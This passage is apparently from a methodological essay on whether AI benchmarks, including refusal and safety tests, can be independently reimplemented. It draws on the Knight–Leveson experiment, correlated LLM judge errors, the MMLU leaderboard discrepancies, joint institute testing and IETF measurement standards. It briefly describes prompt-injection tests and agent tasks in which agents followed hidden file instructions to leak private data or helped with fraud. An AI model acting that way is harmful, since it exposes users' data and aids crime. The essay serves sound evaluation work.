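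Another option is an open-weight judge, a model whose files anyone can download. It will remain available as long as somebody keeps a copy, though that copy will keep making the same mistakes. For some subjects, such as advice on biological weapons, only one proprietary model may be good enough to act as the judge. A test that relies on such a model could still be useful, but it should remain a draft and expire when the model is no longer available.

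### Degrees of independence

Two teams can share a lot even if each has its own working version of a test. The table lists four degrees of separation.

| What the second team does | Errors that a comparison can reveal | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the first team's code | Missing instructions; dependence on one machine or account | Everything in the code |
| Ports the code to another language or harness | Faults in the old libraries; undocumented defaults | Mistakes in the logic, which the port copies |
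| Writes new code from the text, with the same judge | Gaps and ambiguities in the text; ordinary bugs | The judge's mistakes; misreadings that both teams share |
| Writes new code and uses another judge | Quirks of one judge | Mistakes that both judges make; flaws in the prompts |

The provisional level already requires new code by another team, and it should require a different judge too if the judge is a model. Porting the first team's code takes less work, and the scores are more likely to match, but a match would be weak evidence about the specification because the second team could have written the port without reading it.

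### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Comparing two programs reveals only the mistakes they don't share. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often separately written programs fail together. It tested a proposal to make software safer by running several versions and taking the majority's answer, which works best if the versions fail independently.

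Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

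Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126, judging by the paper's test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using teams at separate universities did not prevent shared failures, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities.

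About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task required comparisons with limited precision, so the methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of some parts of the problem rather than the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier project exposed ambiguities in it.

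Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. The same caution applies to benchmarks. Disagreement between two implementations shows that at least one is wrong or the text is unclear, but two teams that agree may still have made the same mistake.

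### Versions written by AI agents

A team can now ask a coding agent to build the second implementation, which would remove much of the cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents and the original specification. Its 69 attempts covered five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 then made no mistakes on a million inputs.

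Two or more of the remaining programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. That is a smaller excess than in 1986, but the count doesn't reflect how many programs failed on each input. The paper's figures for matching pairs imply that 16 programs, written in three languages and by more than one agent product, failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was computing the circle through three points instead of the required smallest circle containing them.

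In 87 of the 907 pairs of programs from different agent products, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing their outputs would probably have shown no difference, so nearly one pair in ten would have looked like a successful replication even though both programs were wrong.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis only partly supports this, because the circle mistake seems to come from bad geometry. They did find a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered because of the same limited-precision comparisons that had caused problems for the students. Benchmark authors don't need to settle who was at fault, since an extra sentence and a worked example would probably have helped in both cases.

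Programs written separately from clear instructions can still fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 12 models were asked to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The problems were chosen partly because their instructions were precise. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of model made much more difference than the language or the style of prompt.

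Two versions written by AI agents are not automatically independent in the sense that promotion requires. If the same model writes both, even in different languages, the second should count for little more than a port. An agent may also have seen the first team's public code during training and could reproduce parts of it without being asked. The first team could reduce this risk by publishing the specification well before the code.

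A ban on AI-written code would be hard to enforce and would waste a useful tool. Before looking for a second team, the authors could have several agents, running on models from different companies, build the test from the draft. Wherever the results differed, the draft would probably need work. A second team could still use an agent for the formal comparison, provided that the agent ran on a different company's model and people on the team had interpreted the specification themselves. In particular, those people should label the borderline responses before seeing the first team's labels.

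### Judges that make the same mistakes

Changing the judge helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The pattern persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

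Kim and colleagues also had each model judge other models, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. Replacing a withdrawn judge with a newer one could therefore shift some of a benchmark's scores even if the tested models had not changed.

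Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. The formula is

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, a pair of judges with that correlation is worth 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

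These were not safety judgments, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes some. On a dataset of safety preferences, ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 2.9 independent ones. Judges from different model families made less similar mistakes on one of the other datasets, but not on another. Adding a second judge from a different company is therefore sensible but may help little. The human check in clause 5 is more valuable, since people are less likely to share a language model's errors. Perhaps it should be a MUST for any test proposed for promotion.

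### What the second team should disclose

Since the degree of independence matters so much, the second team should have to document it. Dusseault and Sparks asked for something similar in RFC 5657, their guidance on implementation reports. If a protocol was not yet in use and had only two implementations, the report was supposed to give their "genealogy", meaning the libraries they were built on and where their code came from. The report also had to name an author who took responsibility for its conclusions.

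The rest of their advice was mostly about keeping reports short and honest. A report did not need to list every MUST and SHOULD, but it should mention any mailing list clarifications that had helped the implementers a great deal, because the next team would have only the text. Knight and Leveson had the same concern. They answered the students' questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone.

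For the refusal test, the genealogy could be half a page long. It might record that two engineers wrote a new harness with a coding agent, name the model behind the agent, and confirm that neither the engineers nor the agent had opened the first team's repository. It would list any shared libraries and identify both judges. It would also list every question the engineers had asked the first team, with the clause that now answers it. If any question had no such clause, the specification would not be ready for promotion, even if the scores matched closely.

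## What happened when AI evaluations were implemented more than once

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU and reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* One was the original code from researchers at Berkeley, another was part of Stanford's benchmark collection HELM, and the third, which the leaderboard used, came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI.

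| Model | Berkeley (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The Berkeley and HELM scores never differed by more than 2.4 points. EleutherAI's version scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower than the other two did and ranked Falcon-40B first. It also scored the three weakest models 7 to 10 points higher than the other two, which placed them little above the 25% expected from guessing.

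All three programs showed the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether the word "Question:" came first. The scoring differed much more. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so the model got no point if that was some other word. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of four complete answers, letter and text together. The scoring probably mattered more than the prompts, but Hugging Face didn't test the two separately, and the Berkeley and HELM prompts weren't identical either.

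Each of these is a defensible way to mark a multiple-choice test, so most of the gap seems to come from an unclear specification. A coding error may have added to it. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user reported that a fault in how the harness split text into tokens lowered LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average.

Meta's published score for LLaMA-65B (63.7%) matches the Berkeley column, but this is weak evidence because Meta's team had adapted the Berkeley code. The match with HELM is more informative. Volunteers then rewrote EleutherAI's version to agree with Berkeley's, which made the scores comparable but meant that any later agreement between those two was a result of the rewrite.

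Scores were also hard to reproduce because many developers' papers didn't describe their prompts well enough for anyone else to recreate them. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini, which scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's paper and 65.2% when outside researchers tested it, both times with five examples in the prompt.

Practice has changed since then. Hugging Face archived the leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models. Epoch AI runs its own tests with documented settings in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Small changes in wording also seem to matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the model's score on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same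 settings varied about as much. Epoch AI also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its results and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. This is the best example of close agreement between separate organizations, although a test this small could easily miss a difference of a few points.

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a program has to find the answer in the text. This removes the earlier dispute over which probabilities to compare, but the program can miss a correct answer or stop the model before it answers.

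### Three institutes test one model

Both faults could have affected a pilot exercise by government institutes in late 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in the Singapore test.

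The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's output. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, so about 60% of the errors it had attributed to the model came from its own setup. Overlooking a correct answer is a coding error, while leaving each team to choose its own length limit suggests a gap in the specification. The network did not say how much each difference contributed.

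The close match after the repair is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been. The institutes looked for faults because their scores differed, and if all three had made the same mistake, they would have had no reason to look. They also knew which scores they were trying to match. Before a benchmark is promoted to a standard, the teams should therefore have to publish their first scores as well as the corrected ones, as the network did for Singapore.

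The second test in the pilot, SQuAD2.0, checks whether a model answers questions from a passage and recognizes when the passage has no answer. The US scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3, on a measure that combines missed answers and wrong ones. The margins of error were under half a point, so random variation can't explain the gap. There was no bug this time, but the three teams had prompted the model differently. The US asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two used basic instructions, and only Singapore included worked examples. A specification that said only "run SQuAD2.0" would have allowed all three approaches.

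The network responded by standardizing. After the next exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, recommended consistent evaluation infrastructure because it makes joint testing more efficient. In that exercise, Singapore ran the main tests itself in all ten languages, which saved work and removed a source of confusing differences. But if its program had again misread the model's answers, there would have been no other full set of scores to reveal the error.

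### Agents with different scaffolds

Implementations of an agent benchmark can differ in far more ways than implementations of a math test. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports over 21,000 runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks, all through one harness. Before that, people had compared four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark generally beat a general-purpose one, doing better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench. On a web browsing test, Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another, so the choice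 of scaffold could have affected which company came out ahead.

The most striking reversal came in December 2025 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must use the code from a published scientific paper to reproduce the paper's results. The leaderboard's team had used a scaffold called CORE-Agent until Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, submitted one that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

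| Anthropic model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

Opus 4.1 goes from first place to last. Some of that may be luck, because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists a single run for each of these entries and its percentages imply a test of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Corrections to the grading later raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%. The team didn't know why the scaffold mattered so much, but suggested that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weak models and hindered strong ones.

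Claude Code wasn't designed to reproduce CORE-Agent, so this was not a second implementation in the IETF's sense, but the difference in scores shows how much a specification leaves open if it doesn't mention the scaffold. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on some dangerous task, and the scores had been the same as here, Opus 4.5's 42% with CORE-Agent would not have triggered them, even though the model could reach 78% with Claude Code. For tests of dangerous capability, the specification could fix one scaffold for comparing models and also require the best result that testers can get with any scaffold on a stated budget.

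### METR's change of framework

METR's tests measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR ran them on Vivaria, a framework it had built, before moving to Inspect. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the two frameworks using five models on the original tasks and three on a revised set. The figures are in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | Revised tasks, Vivaria | Revised tasks, Inspect |
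|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

Every Inspect estimate fell within the margin of error of the Vivaria one, but this is weak evidence that the two agree. The margin for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, partly because it allowed for a different choice of tasks, even though both runs used the same tasks. When METR compared scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better under Vivaria. It thinks these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, but it couldn't identify exactly what had helped them.

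The two frameworks agree closely on the revised tasks, perhaps partly because METR had removed or rewritten tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small part to the framework.

The comparison is little test of METR's written descriptions, because one organization ran both versions and already knew what each task was supposed to test. It is closer to a port than an independent implementation. It is good evidence about frameworks, and more evaluators could publish similar comparisons when they change their software.

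### Tests of refusal and harmful behavior

The evidence so far comes from tests of ability, such as math, where an answer is right or wrong. For refusals and harmful actions, the best public evidence comes from two later exercises by the same network of institutes, now called NAAIMES. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who designs and runs such tests, found no further joint exercise up to November 2026. In both exercises, the institutes scored the same responses with more than one kind of judge, so the results show what happens when only the judge changes.

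In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts concerned violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the institutes then judged the same responses. The model's verdict differed from the human one for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

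Disagreements usually arose when a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which the judge model often accepted. The phrase-matching judge in the invented refusal test made the same mistake with responses that opened with an apology, so using a language model as the judge does not reliably prevent it.

These disagreements are large compared with the differences the test was meant to measure. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, a gap of 11.4 points. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a disagreement of 18.9% need not move a score by that much, but changing the judge could plausibly affect a score as much as changing the model. The true disagreement may also have been higher, because the annotators seem to have seen the judge's labels. Following feedback from this exercise, the organizers kept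 those labels off the main annotation sheet in the next one.

Some of the differences came from the specification. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A team in a country with a longer copyright term would have marked the same answer differently, so a scoring rule that mentions illegal acts needs to be tied to a particular country's law.

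The institutes also altered one of the tests they borrowed. Meta's prompt-injection benchmark checks whether a user can persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions. The institutes put those instructions and the user's text into a single message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less clear which the model should obey. Jailbreaks were the weakest category in most languages, but these scores are not comparable with results from Meta's version.

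The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks tested whether the agent would help with fraud, and others tested whether it would leak private information, for example by following instructions hidden in a file. Both people and two other models judged what the agents did.

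| | Lowest language (%) | Highest language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behavior by the larger agent, according to people | 33 | 57 |
| Safe behavior by the smaller agent, according to people | 14 | 35 |
| Disagreement between people and the larger judge | 15 | 36 |
| Disagreement between people and the smaller judge | 23 | 41 |

The judges tended to be more lenient than people, so they would have made the agents look safer. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. In Farsi, the smaller judge was mostly too lenient about fraud, but more often too strict than too lenient about leaks. Replacing a judge can therefore change which harm looks most serious, even if the overall score stays about the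 same.

Human annotators also disagreed. They had to decide whether an agent may send someone's medical details to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. The instructions didn't settle such cases, so some annotators gave a verdict anyway, while others marked the item as impossible to assess.

The institutes also seem to have calculated pass rates differently. Canada's contribution gives the larger agent's English pass rate as 57.1%, and France's gives it as 60%. Leaving out about eight runs that nobody could assess would raise 57.1% to 60%, but neither institute explained its calculation. A precise formula in the specification would have prevented this discrepancy, which nobody would have noticed if two people hadn't calculated the same number.

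Tests of ability may be a poor guide to how precisely a safety test needs to specify its settings. South Korea's institute varied the larger agent's temperature from 0 to 1, with five runs at each step, and found no significant effect on how safely it behaved. In the hacking part of the same exercise, one model's success rate fell once the temperature went above 0.85, while another's barely changed (the summary of key findings reverses the two models). The second model's default settings limited its choice of words in other ways, which is probably why temperature mattered less. The two parts used different models, so the contrast doesn't show that safety tests are less sensitive in general, only that each test needs its own check.

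### Changes in access to the model

Two teams can run identical code and still test different things if they access the model through different providers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. An intermediary passed on requests incorrectly, so Amazon's service didn't receive the right reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, and low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance.

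Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids doing, so a careful tester would see smaller gaps. Newer models were affected more than established ones, which is a problem for safety testing because people most want results in the first days after a release.

A model's score can depend on the interface used to access it, even when the developer serves the model itself. MiniMax, a Chinese company, reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common standard one. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without telling anyone.

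A model looks safer than it is if its answers on a test of dangerous capability are cut off, or if blank answers are counted as refusals. Anyone with an interest in releasing the model therefore has little reason to look for these errors.

Writing new code is a poor way to find such faults, because a difference in scores could come from either the code or the provider. Running the same code through two providers rules out differences in the code. The institutes did something similar in their second exercise, when Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings in slightly different computing environments. Reusing the first team's code is therefore useful for checking access, even though it would not count toward promotion.

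### What a second implementation exposes

| Cause | Examples | Does a second implementation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear specification | Three ways of scoring MMLU; three prompts for SQuAD2.0; the missing rule on whose copyright law applies | Usually, if the second team works from the text and doesn't ask the first team what it meant |
| Coding error | Answers that Singapore's program missed on GSM8K; the reported token fault in EleutherAI's harness | Yes, if the code is new and the teams haven't made the same mistake |
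| Changed model access | Cut-off answers; a lost setting; a model replaced under the same name | Only if the teams use different access, and then they may blame the code |
| Ordinary randomness | The spread from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond | No. It can look like any of the other three |

Reused code can hide an error for a long time. TAU-bench, another customer-service test, came with an official scaffold that showed the agent a few solved examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some of these examples came from the test itself, but only after they had paid for a full set of runs and searched the logs. Everyone who used the official scaffold would have got the same inflated scores. A team that wrote its own scaffold from a description would probably have avoided the leak, and its lower scores might have prompted someone to investigate.

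The hacking part of the third joint exercise had the same weakness, because the UK, the EU and Australia all ran Cybench with code from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Seah and colleagues also pooled the results without reporting each institute's scores, so readers can't tell whether the three agreed.

Some faults also remain when a second team writes new code. In Intercode, the other hacking test in that exercise, one prompt told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". The mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. A second team that faithfully copied the prompts would have copied the mistake, and its scores would have matched the first team's. The institutes found the mistake by reading transcripts of the agents' attempts. This suggests that when implementations are compared to decide whether a benchmark becomes a standard, the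 comparison should include a sample of transcripts as well as the scores.

The growing use of Inspect creates a similar risk on a larger scale. A shared framework makes results easier to compare and avoids the bugs each team might introduce by writing its own. But if METR, Epoch AI and a government institute all depend on Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results in the same way. When a test supports important decisions, at least one implementation should probably use different software.

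Randomness needs a different remedy, which is for each team to run its own version several times before anyone compares the two. The institutes gave their agents ten attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks. One model had both successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and the other on 49%. If two teams had run identical programs once each, they would have got different results on many individual tasks and might have wasted time looking for a bug that didn't exist.

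## Deciding whether two implementations agree

When two implementations of a benchmark give different scores, somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. The IETF faced this problem with the network measurements it defines, such as one-way delay, the time a packet of data takes to cross a network. Two companies that measure the delay on the same route should get the same answer.

Geib, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *IP Performance Metrics (IPPM) Standard Advancement Testing* (RFC 6576), set out how to check whether implementations of a metric agree. Five months earlier, Housley and colleagues had accepted wide deployment as sufficient proof that implementations interoperate. Geib and colleagues accepted this for protocols but not for measuring systems, many of which never exchange data. They instead required independent implementations to produce statistically equivalent results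 under the same network conditions. An AI benchmark is also a measurement, so of the IETF's rules, this one suits it best.

### The IETF's procedure

The procedure is meant to judge the written definition, and the products serve as evidence about it.

1. The testers check each product against the requirements in the text and record which options it uses.
2. Each product measures the same route several times at once, which shows how much its own results vary.
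3. The products measure that route side by side, under conditions as close to identical as the testers can make them.
4. The testers compare the results statistically.
5. If the results differ by more than measurement error can explain, the testers audit the products together with the text. If the text is unclear or has several legitimate readings, its authors revise it.
6. The testers publish a report on the setup, the results and the precision they reached.

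Identical conditions are hard to arrange on the Internet because packets from two products may take different routes. Geib and colleagues recommend sending all the packets through one tunnel and using an emulator, a machine that deliberately delays or drops packets. For a benchmark, both teams should use the same model version, provider and settings, and alternate their runs in case the provider changes something.

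A benchmark could also have an emulator, a small program that takes the model's place and returns prepared responses. To test the 120-second limit in the refusal test's specification, the program could reply after 110 seconds and then after 130. Geib and colleagues suggest much the same check for lost packets. The program could also return blank responses, or apologies followed by an answer. Because its responses never vary, any difference in how two harnesses handle them points to a fault in a harness's code or in the specification.

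Real results do vary, so the testers need a limit on how far apart two products may be. Geib and colleagues propose this one:

maximum error = same-implementation error + systematic error

The same-implementation error is the largest difference between repeated measurements of the same thing by any one implementation. The systematic error is an allowance for consistent differences with a known cause, such as slightly different network connections. Only the allowance has to be fixed beforehand, because the same-implementation error is calculated from the data. The rule was expected to be especially useful for quantities like packet loss, where each packet either arrives or doesn't. A refusal test has the same form, since each response is either a refusal or not.

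### The Anderson–Darling test

Geib and colleagues use the Anderson–Darling test for continuous quantities, such as delay. The test checks whether two or more sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same source.

Suppose two products each record 300 delays. The tester sorts all 600 from smallest to largest and, at each value, compares the share of each product's delays that are at or below that value. If both products are measuring the same thing, the two shares should rise roughly together. The test adds up the squared gaps between the shares, with extra weight for gaps among the smallest and largest values. It can therefore detect a product that has the right average but occasionally reports extreme delays.

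The result is a P-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the samples came from the same source. If P is below 0.05, the products fail.

The test adds little for a benchmark that gives yes-or-no results, because the proportion of yes results already describes them completely. It would be more useful for graded scores or for the time an agent takes to finish a task.

### NetProbe and Perfas+

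Ciavattone, Geib and colleagues (2012) tried the procedure on one-way delay and reported the results in *Test Plan and Results Supporting Advancement of RFC 2679* (RFC 6808). They compared NetProbe, AT&T's network monitoring system, with Deutsche Telekom's Perfas+. In the main test, in March 2011, each product sent four streams of about 300 packets between two continents, while an emulator added delays of 50 to 150 milliseconds.

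The testers first compared each product with itself. All six pairs of Perfas+ streams passed. One of the six NetProbe pairs failed, with a P of 0.03. This may be because those two streams had traveled in opposite directions, or it may be chance, since six independent comparisons produce at least one failure about a quarter of the time even when nothing is wrong.

The report then gives a combined P of about 0.18 and concludes that both products' delays came from a common distribution. But this P doesn't compare the two products. According to the software's output, which the report reproduces, the common distribution "may change between data sets", and each product's streams made up one data set. The arithmetic confirms this, since the combined statistic, 0.855, is the sum of the two products' separate statistics (0.650 and 0.560) divided by the square root of two. The test therefore found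 only that the streams agreed within NetProbe and within Perfas+. The result would have been the same if Perfas+ had added a full second to every delay.

The conclusion is probably right anyway, because another test in the same report supports it. The emulator added one second of delay and then another. At each step the two products' averages were within about 0.1 milliseconds of each other, and both measured the increase correctly to within 0.2 milliseconds. Ciavattone and colleagues deserve credit for printing the full output, because nobody could have spotted the problem without it. A benchmark body should require reports to include the full output.

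Two other practices in the trial would be risky for a benchmark. In many experiments one stream differed from the rest, and the others passed once the team removed it. If testers may drop outliers after seeing the results, they can make almost any comparison pass. The working group also wanted to settle the limits before comparing the products, but the report says only that some were agreed before the results were published, when people in the group could already have seen the data.

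Both products in the trial also agreed on a result that nobody could explain. They typically measured larger packets as taking 1.1 to 1.5 milliseconds longer than small ones, when the difference should have been about 0.08 milliseconds.

### Passing with less data

On the last day, the team varied how much random delay the emulator added, and analyzed both the full samples and subsets of 75 values. The team repeated the analysis after subtracting the differences between the streams' averages. The table gives the P-values.

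| Added variation | 300 values, uncorrected | 75 values, uncorrected | 300 values, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail (near 0) | Fail (near 0) | Fail (near 0) |
| ±2.5 ms | Fail (near 0) | Fail (0.008) | Pass (0.87) |
| ±5 ms | Fail (near 0) | Pass (0.30) | Pass (0.82) |
| ±7.5 ms | Fail (0.02) | Pass (0.33) | Pass (0.67) |

The report doesn't show how the team grouped the streams here, so these tests may have the same flaw as the main one, but the effect of sample size is still clear. At ±5 milliseconds, the uncorrected samples of 300 failed and the samples of 75 passed, although the 75 values were part of the 300. The products were the same, but the smaller samples had too little data to detect the difference between them.

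Noise also made the test easier to pass. The streams' averages differed by roughly half a millisecond throughout, which was easy to detect when the emulator added no variation and harder when it added a lot. A team that wanted to pass could therefore collect a small sample under noisy conditions. Geib and colleagues knew that very large samples have the opposite problem and fail over trivial differences. They mention a case in which 8,192 measurements always failed. They recommended at least 100 values, which rules out samples of 75, but a team would still have an incentive to keep its sample small and noisy.

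During the same weeks, the team also tested packet loss, which is closer to an AI benchmark score because it is a rate. Ciavattone, Geib and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *Test Plan and Results for Advancing RFC 2680 on the Standards Track* (RFC 7290). This time the team compared the two products directly. In one test, each product sent four streams of 300 packets through an emulator that dropped about 10% of them. Perfas+ recorded an average loss of 12.2% and NetProbe 9.9%. They passed, with a P of about 0.14. But few people would call two implementations of a safety benchmark equivalent if four runs of each gave harm rates of 12.2% and 9.9%.

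In another test, the products passed only because of an adjustment for tied values. The statistic was 1.93 with the adjustment and 2.15 without it, against a limit of 1.96. The software also warned that the P-values might be inaccurate because one sample had fewer than five values.

### Sixteen years to promotion

*A One-way Delay Metric for IPPM* (RFC 2679, by Almes, Kalidindi and Zekauskas) published the original definition of one-way delay as a Proposed Standard in September 1999. In 2001 the working group began to consider how to promote its measurements, but for years its members couldn't agree on how to compare implementations because the definitions left so many choices open. RFC 6576 settled the method in March 2012, and the report on the delay trial came out that December.

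The successor, *A One-Way Delay Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* (Almes, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2016), became an Internet Standard in January 2016, more than 16 years after the metric was first published. The RFC Editor's *STD 81* page still lists it as one. In its *Protocol Action* notice, the IESG described the document as a minor, uncontroversial revision.

The trial did improve the text. NetProbe applied its time limit for lost packets after collecting the data, and Perfas+ had a fixed limit of about a minute, so its users would have had to do the same. The new version explicitly allows applying the limit after collection. It also deprecates a statistic that neither product had implemented.

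### A worked example with 500 prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 500 requests for dangerous help, and its score is the percentage of responses that a judge labels harmful. Two teams build implementations A and B, and each team runs its own implementation four times on the same model. The figures are invented.

| Run | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
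| 4 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Average | 12.2 | 15.2 |

A's highest and lowest scores are 1.2 points apart, as are B's, so the same-implementation error is 1.2 points. Before the comparison, the teams had allowed 1.0 point for systematic differences, such as small differences between their judges. The limit is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 points. The averages differ by 3.0 points, so the implementations don't agree.

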